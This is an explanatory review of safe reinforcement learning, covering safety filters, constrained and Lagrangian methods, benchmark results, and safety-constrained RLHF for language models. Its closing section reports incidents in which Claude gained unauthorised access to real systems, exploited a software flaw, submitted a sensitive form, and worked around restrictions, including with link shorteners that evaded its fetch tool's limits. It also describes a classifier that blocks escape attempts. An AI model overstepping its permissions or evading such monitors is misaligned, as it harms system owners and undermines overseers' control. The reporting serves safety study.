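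The simplest remedy is to leave the filter on after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* says the policy's dependence on the filter is not a problem in that case, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, so that the policy learns to work with it.

### Training the policy to imitate the filter

Sometimes the designer can't keep the safety filter after training. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, train teams of robots to avoid collisions. Their filter needs every robot's position and proposed action, and the number of constraints it checks grows with the square of the team size. When they trained soft actor-critic with the filter and then removed it, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

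They give two reasons. The filter turns many proposals into the same safe action, so the agent overvalues unsafe proposals, as in the cliff example. The filter also prevents near-collisions, so the agent has no training data on how to get out of one.

Their method addresses both. The agent learns only from the actions the robots carried out, using an algorithm that never needs to estimate the value of an untried action. It also trains on artificial states in which robots are about to collide. The filter computes the right action for each of these states, and the policy learns to imitate that action without any robot having to move.

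Policies that used only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes without the filter, though their true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 600 episodes. Policies that observed the whole scene had collisions in 7–8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. A policy trained with three robots ran in teams of up to twenty, but avoided collisions entirely only in teams of up to eight.

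Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small imitation errors do not add up over time when the robots control their velocity directly. Suppose a robot never approaches an obstacle more than 0.1 metres per second faster than the filter would allow, and the filter reduces the permitted speed by 2 metres per second for each metre the robot moves closer to the safety margin. The robot can then cross the margin by at most 5 centimetres, however long it runs. To bound the probability of a collision from the training error, they must also assume that the practice states cover the situations the robots will meet.

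### When restricted exploration still finds the best policy

A restriction on exploration can prevent the agent from finding the best policy, but it doesn't have to. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an agent can learn behind a filter and still reach the highest return of any safe policy. Their conditions are that

- the filter blocks every action that could make a later failure unavoidable and changes no other action,
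- every training episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe,
- the environment and the filter do not change over time, and rewards are bounded,
- the learning algorithm would converge in an ordinary problem of this kind, and
- the same filter stays on after training.

The result applies to the agent and filter together. In the cliff world with the filter described above, the pair always follows the best route, even if the agent proposes stepping into the cliff from every edge cell. A filter that also blocked the whole edge row would still be safe, but it would lower the best return to −15. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend the most permissive safe filter available. In their simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way had no violations during training and performed at least as well as agents without a filter.

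*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) examines when a restricted agent can still find the best policy for the unrestricted problem. If a rule always forbids an action in a certain state, the agent never learns that action's value, but a rule that depends on how the agent reached the state may still let it try every action.

Chen's example is a wheeled robot that is likely to malfunction if it turns right twice in a row. In a grid world where a rule forbids moving right twice in a row, the agent can still try every action in every cell by arriving from different directions. But if it may move right only after two consecutive moves up, it can never move right in the two lowest rows. For known environments without randomness, Chen gives a necessary and sufficient condition for telling in advance whether a rule preserves the optimal policy.

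A training rule that still lets the agent learn the best unrestricted policy does not make the final policy safe. For example, Q-learning can find the best route without ever moving right twice in a row during training, but that route may include two consecutive moves right. If it does and the designer then lifts the rule, the robot will make the moves it previously had to avoid.

| Training method | What the designer removes | What remains |
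|---|---|---|
| Bias with Q-learning and full coverage | The risk term | The policy with the highest return, with no added caution |
| Bias so strong that some actions stay untried | The risk term | Initial values for those actions, which may make them look attractive |
| Bias with Sarsa and a fixed weight | The risk term | Some caution, in the values of earlier choices |
| Sarsa with constant exploration | The random moves | A policy that allows for similar random errors |
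| Constraint on the learned policy | The multiplier and cost signal | A policy within the limit, if training converged and the environment stays the same |
| Filter without a penalty | The filter | No guarantee, and often an unsafe policy |
| Filter with a penalty for interventions | The filter | Sometimes a nearly safe policy, depending on the filter, the task and perhaps the size of the penalty |
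| Filter that the policy learns to imitate | The filter | Safe behaviour in states similar to those it practised on |
| Rule that depends on the agent's path | The rule | Possibly the best unrestricted policy, which may break the rule |

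## How well do constrained methods keep their constraints in experiments?

A constrained learning algorithm can exceed its cost limit for much of training and still exceed it at the end, because it has to search for a policy within the limit using estimated costs and a finite number of updates. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* trained five algorithms on three Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode. Of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task, only three ended with a policy whose average cost was within the limit.

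Several recent studies of why constrained methods violate their constraints find that the multiplier rises only after violations have happened, that learned cost estimates tend to be too low, and that a policy that rarely breaks the limit produces little data about dangerous situations.

### The multiplier reacts late

A Lagrangian method usually starts with a multiplier at or near zero, so at first the agent learns almost as if there were no constraint. For example, the delivery robot from an earlier section exceeded its limit for at least ten episodes in a row before the multiplier was high enough to change its behaviour.

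Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add that a multiplier of zero gives the agent no warning as it approaches the limit. They replace the multiplier with a penalty that starts earlier. Let $g$ be the expected cost minus the limit, so that $g$ is negative while the policy is within the limit. The penalty is

$$\varphi(g) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g \le -\dfrac{1}{\tau^2} \\[2ex] \tau g - \dfrac{1}{\tau}\log\dfrac{1}{\tau^2} + \dfrac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

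With $\tau = 2$, an extra unit of cost adds a penalty of about 0.05 when the policy is ten units below the limit and about 0.5 when it is one unit below. At the limit and beyond, every extra unit adds 2, so the method works like a fixed penalty. An agent that can earn more than $\tau$ points per unit of cost therefore still gains by exceeding the limit further. The agent also receives a bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect the cost, which biases its exploration towards the limit.

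Yang, Wang and colleagues compared seven methods on four running tasks with speed limits, with six training runs each. They set each cost limit at half the cost of an agent trained without constraints. Their method stayed within all four limits on average and had the highest return in two tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a cap on how far each update may change the policy, exceeded three limits. It exceeded two of them slightly, with costs of 259 against a limit of 250 and 467 against 465. In the third task, its cost was 515 against a limit of 450, with a 95% confidence interval of ±294, so its runs differed greatly. Their method's cost in that task was 432 ± 16.

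These figures summarise each method's performance, but the paper shows violations during training only as curves. It also states that its method has fewer total violations than Lagrangian methods, and that the gap grows without end. If violations cannot be negative, the gap can grow this way only if the Lagrangian method keeps breaking the limit forever, which a well-behaved one does not necessarily do.

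To respond sooner, Sootla and colleagues start training with a stricter limit than the real one and relax it while the measured cost stays low. If the real limit is 25, training might begin at 5. They had observed that stricter limits led to smaller bursts of cost. A neural network can also compute a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes the oscillations worse unless the algorithm also reacts immediately to the current violation.

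### The critic underestimates cost

Even a well-adjusted multiplier fails if the agent's cost estimates are wrong. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace many violations to estimates that are too low. An agent trying to reduce its cost favours the action with the lowest estimate, and that estimate is often too low.

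Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. Neither estimate is biased, but the lower of the two is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. The agent then uses the lowest estimate to estimate the cost of earlier actions, which spreads the error to those estimates. As a result, an action that earns a high reward but breaks the cost limit can look safe.

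Gao and colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for two existing methods, PID-Lagrangian and *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO). CPO looks for the best permitted policy within a small distance of the current one. If there is none, it ignores reward and only reduces cost. For both methods, the estimates were consistently lower than the average cost over 1,000 actual episodes.

Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The weight of this extra cost rises when the estimates are too low and falls when they are too high. Gao and colleagues prove that after each update

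$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the limit and $I$ is the expected total of the extra cost. The last term is the same allowance for a change in policy as in the bound by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, with $\varphi$ in place of $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_C$. It can be large here too. For example, an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 adds 28 to a limit of 25. The bound improves on CPO's by $I$, but the proof that the cost estimates become correct requires the extra cost to shrink to zero, so the improvement also shrinks to zero.

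Gao and colleagues trained agents with MICE and competing methods on four navigation tasks and four running tasks for ten million steps, with six runs each and a cost limit of 25. Their learning curves show that MICE broke the limit less than the other methods and earned a similar or higher return, except where a competitor earned more by exceeding the limit. In the running tasks, they report zero constraint violations for MICE throughout training, meaning that the average cost stayed below 25. An agent can achieve that while still running too fast on some steps.

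Making every estimate more pessimistic worked less well than using the memory. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a constant extra cost, the return fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Using the higher of two separately learned estimates reduced the bias but did not remove it.

*SB-TRPO* uses the costs of complete episodes instead of learned cost estimates. Adding learned estimates of reward and cost to its algorithm raised the average cost from 15 to 36 in one task and from 16 to 38 in another, though the reward also rose. Removing learned estimates from CPO had no clear effect, so poor estimates don't explain every violation.

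### Safer policies produce less data about danger

As an agent becomes safer, it sees fewer violations and so has less to learn from about what is dangerous. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the *safety paradox* in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. A poorer estimate of danger can lead the agent to take risks again, making its policy less safe.

Their agent estimates danger by the time $N$ until the first violation:

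$$F(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big]$$

With a discount factor of 0.97, a state that leads to a violation in ten steps has a danger of 0.74, and one that does so in 100 steps has a danger of 0.05. In practice, the agent treats any danger up to 0.1 as safe, so a state that is certain to lead to a violation 76 steps later counts as safe.

They prove that when the agent estimates $F$ from $K$ sample runs, the expected relative error is at most

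$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} + (\ln\gamma)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the time until the first violation. Under some assumptions, both grow as the policy becomes safer.

A walker who starts ten steps from a cliff shows the effect. If each step goes towards the cliff with probability 0.9 and away from it otherwise, the walker falls after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If the probability drops to 0.6, the walker falls after 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 35. For 100 sample runs, the bound on the error rises from about 2% to over 500%. The actual standard error rises only from about 0.8% to 6%, so the paradox is real in this example but the bound greatly exaggerates it.

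The proof also covers only states from which the policy will eventually break the constraint, so it doesn't show that a policy which never breaks the constraint must become unsafe again.

Yang, Teh and colleagues train a second policy to cause violations. Once the main policy's states look safe about 95% of the time, the second policy collects half of the data. The algorithm keeps the two policies similar and reweights the data to correct for the remaining difference. This method biases exploration towards danger to make the main policy safer.

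The experiments covered 14 Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of two million steps each and a cost limit of zero. The table gives averages over the last 10% of training for two navigation tasks. Cost is the number of unsafe steps per episode.

| Method | Point Goal: cost | Point Goal: return | Point Push: cost | Point Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the second policy | 0.09 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 22.7 |
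| Without the second policy | 0.61 | 26.5 | 0.78 | 19.1 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.58 | 24.7 | 0.38 | 21.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 14.7 | 2.27 | 14.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.55 | 3.8 | 5.17 | 1.9 |
| CPO | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all tasks, and the cost kept spiking late in training. With the second policy, violations made up about ten times as much of the data in most tasks, and the danger estimates were more accurate. Using it somewhat more often reduced the cost further, but using it much more often raised the cost again, perhaps because the data then differed too much from what the main policy would produce.

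The cost in the table is for the main policy and excludes the violations that the second policy causes by design. Yang, Teh and colleagues accept these violations because they train in a simulator and need only the final policy to be safe. A robot that learns in the real world would need further protection to use this method.

### When the limit is zero

A cost limit of zero causes a further problem for Lagrangian methods. *SB-TRPO* explains that the multiplier can only rise, because the cost can never be below zero. The agent behaves unsafely for a long time if the multiplier starts too low, and stays overcautious if it becomes too high. CPO can also get stuck with a policy that does almost nothing, because it rejects any improvement that would temporarily raise the cost.

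*SB-TRPO*, first posted in December 2025, requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available, usually 75%. Suppose the best update for safety would lower the cost by 4, while the best update for reward would raise it by 1. The algorithm combines 80% of the first with 20% of the second, which lowers the cost by 3 and leaves some room for improving the reward. It never requires a policy to meet the cost limit during training. A small enough update is guaranteed to lower the cost if the agent can measure exactly how to lower it, but real agents can only estimate this.

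The experiments compared the method with 11 others on eight tasks, using the hardest versions of the navigation tasks. Each method had five runs of 20 million steps. The table gives results from the end of training.

| Task | Method | Episodes without a violation | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
| Point Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 42 | 2.8 |
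| Point Goal | CPO | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| Point Button | SB-TRPO | 47% | 15 | 1.9 |
| Point Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 18% | 76 | 3.2 |
| Point Button | CPO | 76% | 5.8 | −3.2 |
| Car Circle | SB-TRPO | 99% | 0.28 | 7.5 |
| Car Circle | PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 22 | 8.7 |
| Car Circle | CPO | 99% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

SB-TRPO offered a better compromise than the other two but was far from meeting the constraint in the first two tasks. In the five hardest navigation tasks, no method kept more than 93% of episodes free of violations. The safest methods in those tasks mostly had negative returns, so they avoided hazards largely by failing to do the task. These results can't be compared with those of Yang, Teh and colleagues, who used easier versions of the tasks.

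### What an average cost conceals

SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 in Point Goal would satisfy the usual limit of 25. But the share of episodes without a violation shows that the cost was concentrated in a minority of them. Since 68% of episodes had no cost, the others must have averaged about 56.

*SB-TRPO* also reports a *safe reward*, which counts the return of every unsafe episode as zero. This penalizes violations when returns are positive, but an agent that earns −3 in every episode would raise its score to 0 by breaking the constraint.

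Neither figure describes what happened earlier in training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration* aims to fill this gap with *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), the measure of unbroken unsafe runs mentioned in the first section. EMCC divides the longest unsafe run in each episode by the episode's length, so a longest run of eight unsafe steps in a 50-step episode gives 0.16. The algorithm collects episodes in batches, and EMCC takes the highest value in each batch. The paper then averages the worst 10% of these values separately for each third of training.

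The following results are averages over three runs with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Algorithm | Cost per 100 steps, all of training | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Final return | Final cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | CPO | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.4 | 43 |
| Point Goal | SAC-Lagrangian | 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 25.7 | 57 |
| Point Circle | CPO | 5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 35.5 | 13 |
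| Hopper | TRPO-Lagrangian | 17 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 868 | 15 |
| Hopper | SAC-Lagrangian | 72 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1,218 | 265 |

In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot must keep to a speed limit. TRPO-Lagrangian's final policy met the limit, but early in training, the worst batches contained an episode in which the robot sped without a break for about 85% of the time. A benchmark that tests only the final policy would miss these violations.

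CPO shows the opposite pattern in Point Goal. It incurred about 10 units of cost per 1,000-step episode during training, but its final policy averaged 43. That final figure comes from only ten test episodes per run. The worst half of those episodes averaged 85, twice the overall average, so the other half had no cost. A few bad episodes can therefore determine whether a policy passes such a test.

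EMCC has weaknesses too. Each batch contained 10 or 20 episodes for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, but only one for the SAC methods. The highest value among 10 or 20 episodes is usually higher than the value of a single episode, so the measure favours the SAC methods. This may partly explain why SAC-Lagrangian has a lower EMCC than CPO in Point Goal even though its cost per step is six times as high.

Dividing by episode length corrects for agents that keep their total cost low by ending episodes early, such as by falling over. But a single unsafe step in a one-step episode then gets the maximum score of 1, while 100 unsafe steps in a row in a 1,000-step episode get 0.1. A policy that always breaks the constraint briefly can also have a low EMCC. In one of the paper's test environments, TRPO-Lagrangian scored well late in training because it had learned to take the shortest route straight through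 the forbidden area.

These measures work best together. The cost per step shows how much unsafe behaviour there was, EMCC shows how long it lasted at a stretch, and the share of episodes without a violation shows how often it occurred.

### The same risk signal as a bias and as a constraint

No published experiment appears to test García and Fernández's suggestion of using controllability as a constraint, or to compare using any other risk signal as an exploration bias with using it as a constraint while keeping everything else the same.

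Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a safety critic to filter the agent's actions and to limit its policy updates, but they use the two together, so their main results don't separate the effects. Yang, Teh and colleagues include a fixed penalty in their experiments that uses the same cost signal as the constrained methods, but a penalty does more than bias exploration.

A direct test could compare two agents on Gehring and Precup's slippery grid with an added cliff. One agent would subtract weighted risk from its action values, and the other would discard every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. Both would need the same learning algorithm and risk estimates. The experimenter could choose the weight and threshold so that both agents have the same number of accidents in training, then compare their returns and test their final policies without the risk signal. Repeating the test with all rewards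 multiplied by ten would show whether the biased agent becomes less careful, as the earlier calculation with Law's rule predicts.

### Is a constraint without a guarantee only an adaptive penalty?

A constrained learner that regularly breaks its limit is arguably just a penalty method with an automatic adjustment. How these methods work supports this view. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an ordinary algorithm needs only small changes to use a multiplier, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* places Lagrangian methods beside reward penalties at the soft end of its scale.

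Penalty methods also did well in some experiments. Yang, Teh and colleagues found that a fixed penalty of 1 per unsafe step, the same in every task, led to lower costs and higher returns than PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in Point Goal and Point Push. This shows that including a constraint in the problem doesn't guarantee a safer policy, though not that fixed penalties are better than multipliers, because the fixed penalty was used with a stronger underlying algorithm. In the study by Yang, Wang and colleagues, EPO, which uses adaptive penalties, stayed within all four cost limits but had lower returns than the method they proposed.

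The objection is therefore right about protection, because a robot can still hit a wall if the algorithm is able to break its limit during training. Only methods with proofs of safety during training offer a stronger guarantee, and it holds only if their assumptions do.

A constrained learner has a stated limit, so anyone can measure how far it misses. TRPO-Lagrangian, for example, reached a cost of 515, exceeding its limit of 450 by 65. An agent with a fixed penalty and the same cost might have found exactly the trade-off its designer specified. Its cost could also be compared with 450, but that limit would have played no part in its training. In TRPO-Lagrangian, the limit does affect training, because the multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above it.

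The value of this reply depends on where the limit comes from. *SB-TRPO* criticises the usual positive limits as algorithm settings that researchers present as part of the problem. A limit set at half the cost of an unconstrained agent is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how much speeding would be acceptable on a real robot. To establish that, the designer has to derive the limit from the harm a violation would cause, then report violations during training and by the final policy against that same limit.

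## Does the distinction apply to training language models?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. If the model can also use tools, such as a web browser, its actions include tool calls and the state includes what the tools return.

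A language model explores by sampling. It gives every possible token a score and samples the next token from a softmax over these scores, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. Training then makes responses with high rewards more likely. If a chatbot writes something harmful during training, the text usually goes only to a scoring program, so most methods aim to make the finished policy safe. But an agent with live tools can do damage while it explores.

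### The pull of the reference model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer. Its score is the reward. These scores contain errors, so developers penalise the model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a copy from before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

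Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it becomes large when the new model often generates text to which the reference model gives low probability. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training without the penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

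The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) extends to several reference models:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the same formula as for biased exploration, with $-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ as the risk measure and $\beta$ as both weight and temperature. The formula makes responses more or less likely without excluding any that the reference model can produce. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 0.1% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model scores that answer one point below the harmless alternative, the best policy gives it about once in 22 million responses. If the reward model mistakenly scores it one point higher, the best policy gives it 96% of the time.

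*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the best policy. But a softmax gives every token a positive probability, so an ordinary reference model does not exclude any response.

The penalty excludes no response and sets no permitted level of harm, but it changes which policy counts as best. By the three tests from earlier, it is therefore closer to a fixed reward penalty than to a pure exploration bias. It also measures unfamiliarity rather than harm, so if the reference model often gives harmful answers, the penalty pulls the new model back towards them.

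### What the penalty bounds

A small divergence limits how much the average reward can rise. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in average reward over the reference model and $\sigma$ describes the spread of rewards under the reference model, provided that extreme rewards are rare enough. The same inequality applies to a score of 1 for harmful responses and 0 for the rest, for which $\sigma$ is at most 0.5. A divergence of 0.02 then allows the share of harmful responses to rise by at most 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 100 points and restricts nothing.

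Even a tight bound of this kind can allow a rare harm to become much more common. Raising the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 1% requires a divergence of only 0.014. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for this tenfold increase is about 0.0014 points of reward.

A fixed $\beta$ doesn't determine the divergence either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, much as a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier. That controls the distance from the reference model but puts no limit on harm. The paper also proves that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the reference model. A policy can do this by giving slightly more probability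 to a few responses with extremely high scores, which adds little divergence. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this may not be a problem for them.

### Safe RLHF: a separate cost for harm

A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, but the two can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore modelled them separately. People ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or harmful. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a *cost model* $C$, which gives harmful responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

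Dai and colleagues wanted the cost of every response to be at most zero. They considered this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. The problem is a constrained Markov decision process, and the algorithm solves it with a Lagrange multiplier.

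Safe RLHF trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human labellers considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find new training prompts. A better test of the multiplier is the paper's comparison with fixed penalties, at seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

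The method doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and the limit covers only the average learned cost on the training prompts. The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only about 85% in the other two. Researchers still use the same formulation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that also take images, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to test a new algorithm.

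### When very safe answers offset unsafe ones

Peng and colleagues object to limiting only the average cost. Suppose a model gives two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". A robot's crashes can't cancel out in this way, because no episode has fewer than zero crashes, but a language model can offset unsafe responses by being extremely cautious on harmless questions.

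Their method, *rectified policy optimisation* (RePO), counts only the positive part of each cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\,C(x,y)\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the example, the two costs now count as 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the safe response no longer offsets the unsafe one. Training rewards every response for helpfulness but applies the penalty only to unsafe ones. The weight $\lambda$ rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response and never falls.

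Peng and colleagues prove that, if $\lambda$ can grow without limit, this problem is equivalent to requiring a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. In practice they cap $\lambda$ to keep training under control, so the method becomes a penalty once $\lambda$ reaches the cap. Even without the cap, a softmax policy could not meet the requirement exactly, because it gives every harmful response some probability. Peng and colleagues state that they aim to make nearly all responses safe.

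| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

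Safe RLHF easily met the limit on average cost with both models, yet the cost model still rated 9% of responses unsafe for one and 23% for the other. RePO reduced these shares to 4% and 9%. The same cost model guided RePO's training, so its ratings may make RePO look safer than it is. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe, but it mostly rated responses to different prompts, so the gap doesn't show how often GPT-4 and the cost model disagree.

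*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also penalises only the positive part of the cost, but with a fixed weight. According to the paper, this enforces safety on average rather than for each response.

### A limit with a stated confidence

Average costs on a sample of prompts can also look good by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets some prompts aside, trains a model on the rest under a deliberately strict limit, and then tests it on the prompts it set aside. The model passes if

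$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \;\le\; \tau$$

Here $\bar C$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the cost over $m$ test responses, $\tau$ is the limit, and $t$ is a factor from Student's t-distribution that depends on the permitted failure probability $\delta$. If the model fails this test, the method returns no model.

Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10, the limit is zero and $\delta = 0.1$. With 100 test responses, the left side is about 0.8, so the model fails, but with 4,000 it falls to about −0.3 and the model passes.

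Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model whose expected learned cost exceeds $\tau$ is at most $\delta$. They assume that the average cost in the test is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. They also assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so the guarantee may no longer hold if users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

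The 10% is the chance that the whole procedure returns a bad model. It doesn't mean that 90% of responses are safe, and very safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. It also doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 90% chance of being safe. If every model the procedure trained were slightly over the limit, up to 10% of them could pass by luck, and the guarantee would still hold even though every returned model was unsafe.

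The meaning of the limit also depends on how the cost model was trained. Dai and colleagues trained theirs on safety labels as well as rankings, so that zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful. Chittepu and colleagues used only rankings, which determine differences between costs but not where zero falls. Adding 5 to every response's cost would leave the ranking loss unchanged, but it could turn a pass into a failure. A guarantee that the average cost is below zero is therefore weak evidence about actual harm unless someone checks how harmful a response with zero cost is.

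In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, this would be just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. But Chittepu and colleagues created the trials by resampling the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. They also tried five limits from 0 down to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, with ties in the rest.

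Other successors change what the limit applies to or when it takes effect. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates its response.

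### Constrained training for agents that act

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same multiplier to train models that control robots by turning images and instructions into movements. The robot practises in a learned simulation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes constrained training as useful because the model then proposes fewer unsafe actions and relies less on a filter to stop them.

For teams of language-model agents, *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement. In one example, an agent sends a company's secret source code to an outside tool and gets back a better program. If training only penalized the leak, a large enough improvement could outweigh the penalty. The proposed system instead keeps a signed record of what each agent may do, checks critical actions against it, and excludes any run that broke the rules before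 comparing the rest by usefulness. This requires complete records, because the training process can't exclude a run for a leak that wasn't logged.

### Taking the action away

Training can make a tool call very unlikely, but small probabilities still add up over many calls. If the developer removes an agent's permission to submit web forms, or cuts its network connection, the agent can't submit them, whatever the model has learned. Harmful text is harder to block this way, because it consists of the same tokens as harmless text.

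Telling a model that an action is unavailable does not make the action impossible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, the company's language model, gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

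An action filter falls between training a model to avoid an action and removing the action altogether. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The model can still propose the action, so the filter works only if the classifier recognises it.

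Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported less serious incidents with minimal effects outside the company. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

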